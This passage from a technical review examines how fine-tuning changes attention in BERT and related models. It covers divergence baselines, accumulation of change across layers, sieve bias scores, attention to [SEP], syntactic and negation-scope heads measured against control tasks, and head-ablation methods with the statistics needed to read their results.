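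Their results could be used to estimate how much of the change is due to chance. The square root of Jensen-Shannon divergence behaves like an ordinary geometric distance, so the divergences themselves behave like squared distances and add up in the way variances do. If *S* is the part of the change that all runs share on average and *C* is the part that varies by chance, the expected values are

$$E[D(\text{run}, \text{pretrained})] = S + C, \qquad E[D(\text{run 1}, \text{run 2})] = 2C$$

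If a layer's divergence from the pretrained network is 0.20 and the divergence between two runs is 0.10, then *C* is 0.05 and *S* is 0.15, so a quarter of the measured change is due to chance. If the two divergences were equal, half of the change would be due to chance. Hao and colleagues did not make this calculation, and a single pair of runs gives only a rough estimate. *S* may also include changes that are not useful for the task, such as those that any training with the same settings would produce, whatever the labels.

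*Roles of Scaling and Instruction Tuning in Language Perception* (2023) recommends a similar baseline for larger language models, arguing that a divergence is hard to call high or low without a reference value. It takes that value from two models with the same structure, size and training data but slightly different training strategies. Kovaleva and colleagues, Zhao and colleagues, and Younes compared each fine-tuned network only with its pretrained version, so their heatmaps contain an unknown share of chance variation.

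*All Roads Lead to Rome?* (2023) compared several separately trained BERTs and found that after fine-tuning, their vectors in layers 7 to 12 became very different, while their attention weights remained similar, with L2 distances mostly between 0.0002 and 0.0004. These distances are hard to compare with Hao and colleagues' divergences because attention weights average less than 0.01 in a row of 128 tokens, so a small absolute difference can still be a large proportional one.

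Hao and colleagues also compared networks fine-tuned on different datasets to see how much the changes in attention depend on the task. They tested each pair of networks on a mixture of 200 examples from each of the two datasets. In layers 1 to 8, attention was similar for every pair. In higher layers, it was most similar for MNLI and RTE, which are both about entailment. It was less similar for MRPC and RTE, which both use sentence pairs but for different tasks, and least similar for MRPC and SST-2, which differ in both task and input format.

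The training runs differed widely in their number of updates. The counts below are calculated from the batch sizes and numbers of passes that Hao and colleagues report, together with the sizes of the training sets.

| Dataset | Learning rate | Batch size | Passes | Updates (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 0.00003 | 64 | 3 | 18,400 |
| SST-2 | 0.00003 | 64 | 4 | 4,200 |
| MRPC | 0.00001 | 16 | 5 | 1,100 |
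| RTE | 0.00001 | 32 | 5 | 400 |

The differences in training make the result for MNLI and RTE more convincing. The MNLI network received over 40 times as many updates, at three times the learning rate, yet its upper layers resembled the RTE network's more than the MRPC network's did. If the amount of training were the main influence, MRPC and RTE should have been the closest pair. So the changes in the upper layers reflect the task to some extent, along with chance. There is no seed baseline on the same mixed examples to show how far apart two networks trained on the same dataset with different seeds would be.

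### Why change can build up with depth

Changes in the lower layers also shift the attention maps above them, so the maps could change most at the top even if fine-tuning altered all layers equally. These results are therefore not enough to conclude that fine-tuning mainly retrains the upper layers.

Let *x<sub>i</sub>* be the vector for token *i* that enters a layer in the pretrained network, and *M* the product of a head's query matrix and transposed key matrix. Fine-tuning changes *M* by Δ*M* and, through the layers below, shifts each *x<sub>i</sub>* by δ<sub>*i*</sub>. For small changes, the head's score for tokens *i* and *j* then changes by about

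$$x_i\,\Delta M\,x_j^\top + \delta_i M x_j^\top + x_i M \delta_j^\top$$

The first term comes from changes to the head's own parameters, and the other two come from shifts in its inputs. In layer 1, those shifts can come only from changes to the token, position and segment embeddings. In layer 12, they also include the effects of changes to the eleven layers before it.

Suppose every layer adds a shift of the same size and passes on the shifts from earlier layers unchanged. The total shift entering layer *l* is then proportional to *l* − 1 if all the shifts point in the same direction, and to the square root of *l* − 1 if their directions are unrelated. The Jensen-Shannon divergence grows with the square of a small change in the attention scores, so the part due to shifted inputs would be proportional to (*l* − 1)² in the first case and to *l* − 1 in the second.

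| Layer of 12 | Shifts in the same direction | Shifts in unrelated directions |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7% | 27% |
| 7 | 30% | 55% |
| 10 | 67% | 82% |
| 11 | 83% | 91% |
| 12 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages are shares of the divergence in layer 12. In both columns, fine-tuning has altered every layer by the same amount, yet the last two layers change most, as Kovaleva and colleagues found. That ranking alone can't show that fine-tuning acts mainly on the last two layers. A sudden jump near the top would be better evidence, because this simple kind of accumulation is gradual. Hao and colleagues' curve shows little change up to the middle layers and drastic change in the last ones, which suggests that fine-tuning does act mainly on the last layers. Their finding that restoring one lower layer's pretrained parameters hardly affected the final vectors suggests the same.

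For each head, Younes measured the cosine similarity between the pretrained and fine-tuned query, key and value matrices. The matrices had changed little in either language. They changed most in the lowest layers, whereas attention changed most in the highest. Younes also followed individual tokens through the first test sentence in each language. For the 15 most affected tokens, the vectors entering the network were almost identical before and after fine-tuning, but those in the middle and last layers had clearly changed. For some Arabic tokens, the similarity in the last layer was as low as 0.02. Younes concludes that small changes in the lower layers accumulate through the higher ones.

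This is good evidence that a head's attention can change a lot without a large change in its own matrices, but it doesn't show that accumulation explains the whole pattern. The comparison leaves out the output matrices and the feed-forward networks, which also shift the vectors, and even a small change in a head's matrices can produce different maps if it affects important scores.

A reviewer of Wu and colleagues' paper offered another explanation, that the pattern may result naturally from backpropagation, which carries the error signal from the output down through the layers. Wu and colleagues agreed, but added that in XLNet they were finding larger gains from fine-tuning the middle layers. The reviewer's explanation would be strongest if the signal weakened on the way down, so that lower layers took smaller steps. But Hao and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained with Adam, which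 scales each parameter's step by the recent size of its gradients, so a layer that receives smaller gradients does not necessarily change less.

### Where newer models change

Accumulation may not dominate in every Transformer, so the top layers may not always change the most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) studied two Transformers that process recordings of brain activity. As in BERT, their early layers had nearly identical attention before and after fine-tuning, but the depth at which the maps began to differ varied with the task. In one model, consistent differences began at layer 16 on one movement task and at layer 6 on another. On a third task, no clear difference appeared at any depth, perhaps because the pretrained model already carried the information the task required.

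Changes can also be concentrated in the middle layers. *The Emergence of Relevance Through Axiomatic Attention Patterns During LoRA Fine-Tuning* (2026) examined a 32-layer language model trained to judge whether a document is relevant to a search query. LoRA leaves the pretrained matrices fixed and trains small additions to them. Fine-tuning increased attention between query and document throughout layers 8 to 22. It also increased attention to rare words in layers 8 to 19, but decreased it from layer 20 on. These results measure particular kinds of attention, not the total change, so the overall shift could still be larger near the top.

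*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026), which studied how errors in the training data affect attention, provides the clearest contrast with BERT. Most of the shift was in the first layers in GPT-2 and Qwen2, and generally from the first layers to the middle in Llama-2. The shifts were very small, and they reflect the effect of noisy data rather than of fine-tuning as a whole. Even so, changes near the input evidently don't have to grow in later layers. For ordinary fine-tuning, *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* found that how attention change was distributed across layers depended on both the task and the model.

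## What the changed heads attend to

To understand how a head's attention has changed, researchers have to look at which tokens gain attention and which lose it. The size of the change alone doesn't distinguish a layer 12 head that has learned to link a question word to its answer from one that has only moved weight from [SEP] to a comma.

### Map types after fine-tuning

Kovaleva and colleagues used their classifier to sort the attention maps of models they had fine-tuned on seven GLUE tasks by type. Heterogeneous maps, the type they thought most likely to carry linguistic information, made up 32 percent of maps on MRPC and 61 percent on QQP, with the other tasks in between. Without the same count for pretrained BERT, we can't tell whether fine-tuning made heterogeneous maps more or less common.

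Kovaleva and colleagues expected fine-tuning to create vertical stripes on words that matter for the task. To check, they measured each head's attention to nouns, verbs, pronouns, subjects, objects, negation words and the special tokens. For each type, they added up the weight it received from all the tokens in the input and divided by the input's length. The stripes fell almost entirely on [CLS] and [SEP]. On every task, [CLS] received more of this attention in earlier layers and [SEP] received more in later layers.

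After fine-tuning on MRPC, RTE and QQP, some heads attended more to nouns and direct objects than they had in pretrained BERT. After fine-tuning on QNLI, some attended more to negation words. But these weights were negligible compared with those on [CLS] and [SEP], and Kovaleva and colleagues concluded that the stripes in the attention maps generally come from pretraining.

The classifier uses only the [CLS] row of the last layer. In that row, the most weight went to tokens a person wouldn't use to decide whether two sentences agree: [SEP] on MRPC, SST-2, QQP and MNLI, and punctuation on STS-B, RTE and QNLI.

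### A score for what a head prefers

Total weights are hard to compare across kinds of token, because a large group of tokens collects more weight than a small one even if the head has no preference. Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2021) corrected for this in *The heads hypothesis*. For each of four roles that a head might have, they listed the tokens that a given token should attend to, and called this list a sieve. The sieve for a local head holds the tokens at most two positions away. For a block head, it holds the tokens of the same sentence; for a delimiter head, it holds [CLS] and [SEP]; and for a syntactic head, it holds the token's grammatical partners, as identified by a parser.

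The sieve bias score is the average weight on the tokens in the sieve, divided by the average weight on all *n* tokens of the input:

$$\beta = \frac{\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{ts}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_{tj}} = \frac{n}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \alpha_{ts}$$

Here *t* is the token the row belongs to, and |*S*| is the number of tokens in its sieve. The second form follows because each row sums to 1. A score of 1 means no preference, and a score of 3 means tokens in the sieve get three times the average weight.

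An example input has 25 tokens: [CLS], 11 words, [SEP], 11 more words and a final [SEP]. The table gives an invented attention row for one of the words before and after fine-tuning.

| Sieve | Weight before | Score before | Weight after | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The two [SEP] tokens | 0.60 | 7.5 | 0.40 | 5.0 |
| [CLS] | 0.05 | 1.25 | 0.05 | 1.25 |
| The 11 words of the same sentence | 0.175 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.63 |
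| The 11 words of the other sentence | 0.175 | 0.40 | 0.275 | 0.63 |

A head's score varies a lot between inputs, and a few extreme inputs can raise its average, so Pande and colleagues used a hypothesis test to assign roles. They scored each head on 1,000 inputs from each task and gave it a role only if they could reject, at the 5 percent level, the hypothesis that its true mean score for that role was 3 or less. They chose 3 because the mean over all heads and roles was about 2.8. With this threshold, few cases were borderline, as only 1.8 percent of the p-values lay between 0.05 and 0.95. A head could have more than one role.

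In models fine-tuned on QNLI, QQP, MRPC and SST-2, an average of 73 percent of heads counted as delimiter heads and 9 percent had no role. Between 42 and 89 percent of the syntactic heads, depending on the task, were also local, because grammatically related words are often close together. In the last three layers, attending to delimiters was often the only role any head had.

The block role is harder to interpret. In the example above, even a head with all of its weight within the sentence would score 25/11, or about 2.3, which is below the threshold. Averaging over the words of both sentences gives the same maximum, however the 22 words are divided between them. But Pande and colleagues report many block heads in layer 1 on all three two-sentence tasks, so they must have defined or averaged the block score differently from how the formula reads.

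After fine-tuning, the average delimiter score fell in the last four layers, mainly because heads attended less to [SEP], while attention to [CLS] changed little. The average block score rose in these layers. Both scores hardly changed in the first four and middle four layers. This fits the finding that attention maps change most near the top, and gives some detail about how they change.

The comparison is less rigorous than the assignment of roles. It relies on plain averages, each covering 48 heads, and Pande and colleagues did not test whether the changes were larger than chance. The rise in the block score may also be partly automatic. In the table, the head has no preference for its own sentence before or after fine-tuning, but its block score rises by more than half because the weight that leaves [SEP] shifts to other tokens. Showing that heads came to favor their own sentence would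 require comparing attention to the two sentences with the special tokens left out.

### More attention to [SEP] or less?

The 2020 survey by Rogers and colleagues, citing Kovaleva and colleagues, states that fine-tuning changed the last two layers so that attention focused on [SEP] instead of on linguistically interpretable patterns. If that is right, attention to [SEP] should rise in the last layers, but Pande and colleagues found that it fell.

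Kovaleva and colleagues used the standard pretrained BERT-base and Devlin and colleagues' fine-tuning settings, whereas Pande and colleagues pretrained their own BERT-base on Wikipedia and a collection of older books for about 300,000 steps, less than a third of the original number. They fine-tuned it at learning rates two to ten times as high as Devlin and colleagues' and with a different optimizer, LAMB, which scales each layer's step to the size of its weights. As a result, the last layers may have changed more during fine-tuning than those of a typical BERT. This could make a fall in [SEP] attention larger than usual, but it is no reason to expect a rise under the standard settings.

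The choice of measure doesn't explain the conflict either. If the inputs are the same before and after fine-tuning, *n* and |*S*| stay fixed, so the sieve bias for [SEP] rises and falls with the total weight on [SEP].

The conflict seems to come from the baseline. Kovaleva and colleagues reported how much weight [SEP] gets after fine-tuning but gave no pretrained figure for comparison, and the survey presented that level as a change. Clark and colleagues had found that [SEP] already gets much of the attention in pretrained BERT, so one would expect a high level after fine-tuning even if nothing had changed. Kovaleva and colleagues themselves traced the stripes to pretraining.

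[SEP] therefore most likely remains the main target of the upper layers' attention after fine-tuning, but receives less of it than before. The evidence is mostly Pande and colleagues' averages, and nobody seems to have checked this on standard BERT with several fine-tuning runs.

Both sides explain their findings with Clark and colleagues' idea that a head attends to [SEP] when its function doesn't apply. Rogers and colleagues use it to explain a rise in attention to [SEP], inferring that fine-tuning teaches BERT what to ignore, while Pande and colleagues use it to explain a fall, inferring that specialized heads are idle less often. Because the idea fits both results, it can't help decide between them.

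*Inducing brain-relevant bias in natural language processing models* (2019) provides some independent support for a fall in attention to [SEP]. It describes a BERT fine-tuned to predict recordings of people's brain activity. In layers 8 and 9, this model's [CLS] token attended less to [SEP] than in pretrained BERT. The paper leaves open whether this was due to the unusual task or happens in any fine-tuning. Pande and colleagues' results on four ordinary tasks make it more plausible that this happens in any fine-tuning, although they averaged over all rows, not just the [CLS] row.

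Fine-tuning may well change the [CLS] row more than the rest of the attention map. *Pretrained Transformers for Simple Question Answering over Knowledge Graphs* (2020) compares BERT before and after training on questions such as "What songs have Nobuo Uematsu produced?" Attention averaged over the network kept roughly the same pattern, but the [CLS] row, which had mostly focused on punctuation before fine-tuning, looked very different. These observations come from inspecting a handful of questions by eye.

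*On the Interplay Between Fine-tuning and Sentence-level Probing for Linguistic Knowledge* (2020) found that when RoBERTa was fine-tuned with a classifier that reads the [CLS] vector, the entropy of the [CLS] row rose sharply in the last three layers, so [CLS] drew on more of the sentence. The paper suggests that a classifier that reads the average of all the token vectors has less need of this change, because the average already covers the whole sentence. BERT may also need it less, because its pretraining includes judging whether two passages belong together, a task that RoBERTa's pretraining omits. Clark and colleagues attributed the broad [CLS] attention in BERT's last layer to this task. If they are right, RoBERTa would have to learn that broad attention during fine-tuning, while BERT already has it from pretraining.

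### Single sentences

Averaging attention over a thousand inputs can hide a change that affects only a few words in each, so some researchers have compared attention on individual sentences.

*Attention Flows* (DeRose, Wang and Berger, 2020) presents a visual tool that shows the attention links of pretrained and fine-tuned BERT-base side by side. The tool starts from [CLS] in the last layer and marks every token to which at least one of the 12 heads gives more than a chosen attention weight. It repeats this for each marked token in the layer below, and so on down to the input.

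DeRose and colleagues' most suggestive cases come from MRPC, a paraphrase task with sentences from the news. In one pair that were not paraphrases, the fine-tuned model linked "said" to the phrases that distinguished the sentences, "claims were preposterous" and "address the court". In another pair, it linked "looking to" in one sentence to "solid chance to" in the other, while the pretrained model linked "looking to" only to nearby words. In the pretrained model, [CLS] attended more to phrases that occur in both sentences, such as the name of the racehorse Funny Cide. They concluded that fine-tuned BERT, unlike pretrained BERT, attends to the words that distinguish sentences with different meanings.

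They describe similar cases for two other tasks. On RTE, pretrained BERT tended to focus on nouns, and the fine-tuned model on verbs and prepositions that relate the nouns to each other, such as "located in". On QNLI, the fine-tuned model often connected the question word with the span that answers it, for example "what" with "more than 50%", although the task only requires it to decide whether the sentence contains an answer, not to locate the answer exactly.

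All of these are illustrations that DeRose and colleagues chose, and they name the lack of a method for selecting examples as a limitation of the tool. The links also depend on the threshold, and with 12 heads in every layer, a determined user can probably find a path between most pairs of words. The claim about paraphrases would be easy to test by measuring the share of attention that goes to unmatched words across all 408 MRPC validation pairs, before and after fine-tuning.

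In *75 Languages, 1 Model*, Kondratyuk and Straka (2019) fine-tuned a multilingual BERT as a parser on Universal Dependencies, a collection of sentences annotated with grammatical relations, in 75 languages. They show how the attention of one head in layer 11 changed on one English sentence. Before fine-tuning, the head attended mostly to previous words and punctuation. Afterward, it attended to neighboring word pieces, prepositions, articles and adjectives. They saw similar behavior in 13 other heads on the same sentence, and concluded that attention had become sparser and more sensitive to phrase boundaries.

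Kondratyuk and Straka report one measurement, of BERT's vectors rather than its attention. They trained a linear probe to recover the grammatical links between words from the distances between the words' vectors. The probe found 65.5 percent of the links with pretrained BERT and 79.7 percent after fine-tuning on annotated English sentences. They took this as a sign that the attention weights had learned grammar, although the feed-forward networks and value matrices could also have produced the improvement. Rogers and colleagues mention the parser as a possible exception to their view that fine-tuning doesn't create interpretable attention, and point out that nobody had evaluated its attention quantitatively.

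### Grammatical relations and phrases

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, tested attention heads on a whole set of annotated sentences. They fine-tuned BERT-large on CoLA, the test of whether a sentence is grammatical, and on MNLI. Like Clark and colleagues, they took the word with the most attention, excluding [CLS] and [SEP], as a head's guess at the grammatical partner. For each relation, they reported the accuracy of the best of the 384 heads.

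| Relation | Pretrained (%) | After CoLA (%) | After MNLI (%) | Fixed distance (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 60.7 | 59.7 | 59.5 | 40.4 |
| Object | 86.4 | 84.2 | 83.0 | 40.5 |
| Adjective to its noun | 84.0 | 86.4 | 81.7 | 78.7 |
| Adverbial clause ("left *because it rained*") | 26.6 | 28.0 | 34.5 | 10.2 |
| Clause as subject ("*what she said* matters") | 48.1 | 51.9 | 63.0 | 25.9 |

Accuracy barely changed for most relations, and it was similar or slightly higher after fine-tuning on CoLA than on MNLI. But for the two relations that involve whole clauses, it rose by 8 and 15 points after fine-tuning on MNLI. Htut and colleagues suggested that a task about meaning, such as MNLI, encourages attention over longer distances.

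The larger gain is weaker evidence than it looks because the test sentences probably contain only 27 clauses as subjects. Every accuracy reported for them, across seven models and baselines, is a whole number of twenty-sevenths. The rise from 48.1 to 63.0 percent would then mean 17 correct instead of 13. Another pretrained version of BERT-large, which distinguishes capital letters, scored 55.6 percent (15 of 27) without fine-tuning. The gain for adverbial clauses has less of this problem, but it too comes from a single fine-tuned model.

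Reporting only the best head also limits what we can conclude from the null results. If fine-tuning improved twenty mediocre heads but none of them surpassed the best one, the table would not show the improvement. Because Htut and colleagues left out the special tokens, they also would not have noticed attention weight moving from [SEP] to words in general. Their results are therefore compatible with those of Pande and colleagues.

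In *Have Attention Heads in BERT Learned Constituency Grammar?*, Luo (2021) averaged over all the heads in each layer and looked at phrases instead of pairs of words. Luo's method groups neighboring words with similar attention rows into the same phrase and places a boundary between those whose rows differ a lot. It first cuts the sentence where the rows differ most, then cuts each part the same way until it has a complete tree, which can be compared with a human annotation.

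In BERT-base and RoBERTa-base, fine-tuning had little effect on these trees in the lower layers. In the upper layers, their average quality rose after fine-tuning on the inference tasks, MNLI and QNLI, and fell after fine-tuning on the similarity tasks, QQP and STS-B. This suggests that how the upper layers change depends on what the task requires. Judging inference might require more information about who did what to whom than judging similarity does.

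The best head of pretrained BERT reached an F1 of 39.47, almost the same as the 39.46 reached by a rule that ignores the sentence and always branches to the right. The method adds a bias toward right-branching trees, which may account for much of the head's score. After fine-tuning, the best head scored between 39.48 and 39.97. Results for particular kinds of phrase varied more. The best head found 57 percent of prepositional phrases before fine-tuning, 65 percent after QNLI and 51 percent after QQP. For noun phrases, the share rose from 46 to 51 percent after QNLI but fell to 45 percent after MNLI, although both are inference tasks. Luo gives no results for repeated runs, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

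### Negation against a control task

Fine-tuning changes attention in many heads, and some could become better at finding subjects or phrases by accident. Even a reliable improvement in a linguistic skill may therefore have nothing to do with the content of the task. Zhao and Bethard (2020) raised this objection to Htut and colleagues' results in *How does BERT's attention change when you fine-tune?* and designed an experiment to address it.

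They studied the scope of negation, which means the words that a negation applies to. In "and you know not whether for good or ill", a line from Arthur Conan Doyle, the cue is "not" and the scope is everything except "and". Their hypothesis was that some heads make words within the scope attend to the cue. They treated each head as a classifier that places a word in the scope if its largest attention weight falls on the cue:

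$$\text{in scope}(i) = 1 \ \text{ if } \ \arg\max_j \alpha_{ij} = \text{cue}, \ \text{ otherwise } 0$$

This method needs no extra training, so it works the same way before and after fine-tuning. Each head was scored on precision (the share of the words it placed in the scope that belonged there), recall (the share of words in the scope that it found) and F1.

In pretrained BERT-base, head 4 of layer 8 had the highest F1, at 53.8. Placing every word in the scope would give an F1 of 50.7, but with a precision of 34 percent, compared with 76 percent for the head. The best fixed-distance rule reached only 20.4. The same head was also the best on a second dataset of product and film reviews. Whether a word was in the scope explained its attention to the cue far better than its distance from the cue did.

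Zhao and Bethard then fine-tuned BERT-base to label every token as inside or outside the scope, using 662 examples from Conan Doyle's stories with the cue marked by braces. For the control task, they kept the same sentences and the same two labels but gave each distinct token a fixed, arbitrary label, in proportions close to those of the real task. A model can learn this task only by memorizing each token's label, so knowledge of negation doesn't help. They trained ten models on each task with different random seeds.

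The models learned both tasks well, with an F1 of 92.8 for negation and an accuracy of 95.9 percent for the control labels, counting only tokens that appeared in training. The table shows how well the heads then classified negation scope, with standard deviations over the ten runs.

| Heads of BERT-base | Pretrained F1 | F1 after control task | F1 after negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 144 | 9.0 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
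| Head 4 of layer 8 | 53.8 | 53.1 ± 6.7 | 67.7 ± 7.9 |

Both gains over the control task were statistically significant. This is the best evidence that fine-tuning BERT can strengthen a recognizable pattern of attention because the task requires it. The control and the repeated runs were necessary because, as the standard deviations show, training on meaningless labels moved the F1 of head 4 in layer 8 by several points in either direction. A single model compared only with its pretrained version could therefore have shown a gain or a loss unrelated to negation.

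The improvement also carried over to different text. Zhao and Bethard ranked the heads by F1 on the Conan Doyle stories and again on the reviews, then compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. Tau was 0.415 before fine-tuning, 0.409 after the control task and 0.516 after the negation task. The two rankings therefore put a pair of heads in the same order about 71 percent of the time before fine-tuning on negation and 76 percent after.

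The heads that were already good at detecting negation were not especially likely to improve. In BERT-base, a head's F1 before fine-tuning had almost no relation to its gain (an average tau of 0.08), and in the other three models the relation was weakly negative. So fine-tuning didn't simply strengthen the heads that were already good at this after pretraining, although the best one did improve.

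The attention of single heads accounts for only part of what the model learned. After fine-tuning, the whole network found 90 percent of the words in the scope, while head 4 of layer 8 found 59 percent and the average head found fewer than 7 percent. Zhao and Bethard suggest that words may also attend to the cue indirectly, through other words that attend to it.

Results for larger models are less clear. The table gives the average F1 over all heads in each of the four models they tested.

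| Model | Pretrained | After control task | After negation task |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 9.0 | 9.0 ± 0.4 | 11.1 ± 1.2 |
| RoBERTa-base | 12.1 | 12.0 ± 0.5 | 13.4 ± 1.4 |
| BERT-large | 5.9 | 8.3 ± 0.2 | 8.0 ± 2.3 |
| RoBERTa-large | 9.4 | 11.5 ± 1.3 | 13.2 ± 2.7 |

All four models improved significantly on their pretrained versions after the negation task, but only the two base models improved significantly more than with the control. Zhao and Bethard concluded that the large models may represent negation in some other way, since they solved the task at least as well as BERT-base.

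That conclusion is less secure than the positive one for the base models. RoBERTa-large scored higher after the negation task than after the control, but results varied so much between runs that ten of each may have been too few to establish a real difference. In BERT-large, the control task evidently changed how the heads handle negation, which it was not supposed to do. All ten models memorized the arbitrary labels perfectly, and the agreement between the two rankings of heads fell from 0.48 to almost zero, whereas it was 0.53 after the negation task.

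In BERT-base, the largest gains were in layers 6 to 10. Kovaleva and colleagues found the largest overall change in attention in layers 11 and 12, though on tasks that assign one label to the whole input. The difference in tasks probably does not explain the discrepancy, because Younes also found that attention changed most in BERT's upper layers on named-entity recognition, where every word gets a label. Zhao and Bethard did not measure the total change in their models, so the results cannot be compared directly. But if their models followed the usual pattern, most of the change in the last two layers did not involve attention to the negation cue, and the layers where the attention maps changed most were not the ones where heads became much better at what the task required.

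## Disabling heads and layers after fine-tuning

To find out which heads and layers a fine-tuned network depends on, researchers disable one head or layer, leave the other parameters unchanged, and measure how far the score falls. The result varies with what they substitute for the head's normal output.

### Three ways to disable a head

Uniform ablation replaces every weight in the head's attention map with 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of tokens in the input, so every token receives the same average of the values. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, which removes the values as well. Mean ablation sets the output to its average over a set of inputs, which removes only the part that varies from input to input.

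$$o_i^{\text{uniform}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} v_j, \qquad o_i^{\text{zero}} = 0, \qquad o_i^{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{m=1}^{N} o_i^{(m)}$$

How much each method disturbs the network depends on what the head was doing. The earlier example, "[CLS] dogs bark [SEP]", can illustrate this with each of the four value vectors reduced to a single number (1, 6, 2 and 0). One head has the same attention row as before (0.07, 0.53, 0.20, 0.20). Another is idle and puts most of its weight on [SEP] (0.02, 0.04, 0.04, 0.90). The four values and the means over many inputs are invented.

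| Output for "bark" | Normal | Uniform | Zero | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head that attends to "dogs" | 3.65 | 2.25 | 0 | 3.00 |
| Idle head | 0.34 | 2.25 | 0 | 0.50 |

Zero ablation changes the working head most. Uniform ablation changes the idle head most, because that head was adding almost nothing and now sends every token an average of the whole sentence. BERT probably has many idle heads, since [SEP] receives over half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 of pretrained BERT-base, and Rogers and colleagues note that special tokens contribute less when vector lengths are taken into account. In those layers, uniform ablation may do more damage than removing the head.

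Uniform ablation changes very little in a head that already attends broadly, even if the network relies heavily on the average it outputs. Since BERT's broad heads are mostly in the lower layers, a small effect in one of those layers is weak evidence that its attention is unimportant.

Zero ablation can disrupt the layers above a head even if the head carried little information. For example, if a head's output stays between 4 and 6 on every input, those layers have trained with values near 5, never with zero. Mean ablation avoids this problem by setting the output to its average, but it can also produce unnatural values. If a head outputs 0 on half of all inputs and 10 on the other half, its mean is 5, which it never outputs.

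Papers use the names of ablation methods loosely. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025), a study of the Pythia language models, sets a head's query and key matrices to zero and calls this zero-ablation. But a head whose attention scores are all zero attends equally to every available token, so the method is closer to uniform ablation.

Disabling a head also changes the inputs to every later layer, so later heads may attend to different tokens. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (2025) describes a way to keep later attention fixed. The model first processes the input with all heads working, and the program records every attention map. The model then processes the input again with one head's output set to zero, using the recorded maps, so that only the values in later layers can change. The results were similar to those of ordinary zero ablation, which suggests that shifts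 in later attention accounted for little of the effect in the models studied.

### Flattening attention in one head or one layer

Kovaleva and colleagues applied uniform ablation to their fine-tuned BERT-base models and found that the score fell or rose depending on which head they disabled. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on STS-B to 1.2 on MRPC. Disabling all 12 heads of layer 1 raised the RTE score by 3.2 points, but on QNLI and MNLI they report a drop of up to 0.2 points.

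The last two layers are of most interest because their attention maps changed most during fine-tuning. Kovaleva and colleagues don't report separate results for them in their discussion, and it is unclear whether the limit of 0.2 points applies to every layer or only to layer 1. If it applies to every layer, flattening layer 11 or layer 12 reduced the number of correct answers by at most about 11 of 5,463 on QNLI and 20 of 9,815 on MNLI. The effect of flattening both at once would still be unknown.

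A very small drop in performance from ablating layer 12 would be hard to interpret. The classifier uses only the [CLS] row of that layer's attention, and in pretrained BERT this row is already close to uniform. If it stays broad during fine-tuning, replacing its weights with uniform ones will barely change it.

### How much nine answers can show

The gain of 3.2 points on RTE corresponds to about nine of the 277 validation examples. Disabling a layer usually corrects some answers and spoils others, so whether a net gain of nine could be chance depends on how many answers changed in each direction. If disabling the layer had no systematic effect, each changed answer would be equally likely to go either way. The table gives the probability, under that assumption, of a difference of nine or more in either direction, for three combinations of corrected and spoiled answers that produce the gain.

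| Wrong answers corrected | Right answers spoiled | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0 | 0.4% |
| 13 | 4 | 4.9% |
| 20 | 11 | 15% |

The net gain alone isn't enough to distinguish these cases. It is also one of the most striking results from 84 comparisons, covering 12 layers on seven tasks. If there were no real effects, about four of the 84 would still be significant at the 5 percent level by chance.

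Another fine-tuned copy of BERT might not show the same gain. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) fine-tuned BERT-base on RTE with five random seeds and got an average accuracy of 63 percent, with a standard deviation of 3 points. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Pre-trained BERT Networks* (2020) reports 66.2 percent, plus or minus 3.6. Changing the seed therefore moves the RTE score about as much as flattening layer 1 did. A single copy can't establish a general fact about layer 1, though seed variation doesn't make the gain an accident, since the scores with and without flattening came from the same copy.

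The single-head gains have a similar problem, because each is the best result from 144 heads. Suppose disabling any head of an MRPC model changed six of the 408 answers at random. All six would go from wrong to right with a probability of 1 in 64, so about two of the 144 heads would appear to improve the model by 1.5 points, more than the largest gain that Kovaleva and colleagues found.

They also found that on MRPC and RTE, disabling a randomly chosen head raised the score on average, which selection of the best head can't explain. But because all the heads belong to the same network, disabling any one of them could change the same few borderline answers in the same way. Rogers and colleagues list examples of similar gains in translation and summarization. It seems likely that some heads slightly harm performance on some tasks, but the evidence doesn't identify them reliably.

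### Removing heads one at a time

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, used zero ablation on BERT-base fine-tuned on MNLI. Removing any one head usually changed accuracy very little, and sometimes raised it. They ran the same test on a translation model, where only 8 of the encoder's 96 heads had a statistically significant effect, and removing four of those eight improved the translations.

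They also repeated the single-head test on MNLI's second validation set, which has the same task but text from different sources. The effects of removing each head had a correlation above 0.5 between the two sets, so the small differences between heads are partly real, at least within one fine-tuned network.

Michel and colleagues then removed all the heads in a layer except one. They chose the head to keep in two ways: by its accuracy on the validation set itself, and by its accuracy on 5,000 training examples. The table shows the change in validation accuracy.

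| Layer | Best head on validation set (points) | Best head on training examples (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 2 | +0.10 | −0.02 |
| 3 | −0.14 | −0.26 |
| 4 | −0.53 | −0.53 |
| 5 | −0.29 | −0.29 |
| 6 | −0.52 | −0.52 |
| 7 | +0.05 | +0.05 |
| 8 | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| 9 | −0.96 | −0.96 |
| 10 | +0.07 | +0.07 |
| 11 | −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 12 | −0.12 | −0.15 |

The largest losses are in layers 8 and 9. Layers 11 and 12, where attention usually changes most, lose less than 0.2 points each. However, the test shows only whether a layer needs more than one head. A layer could lose nothing and still depend entirely on a single head.

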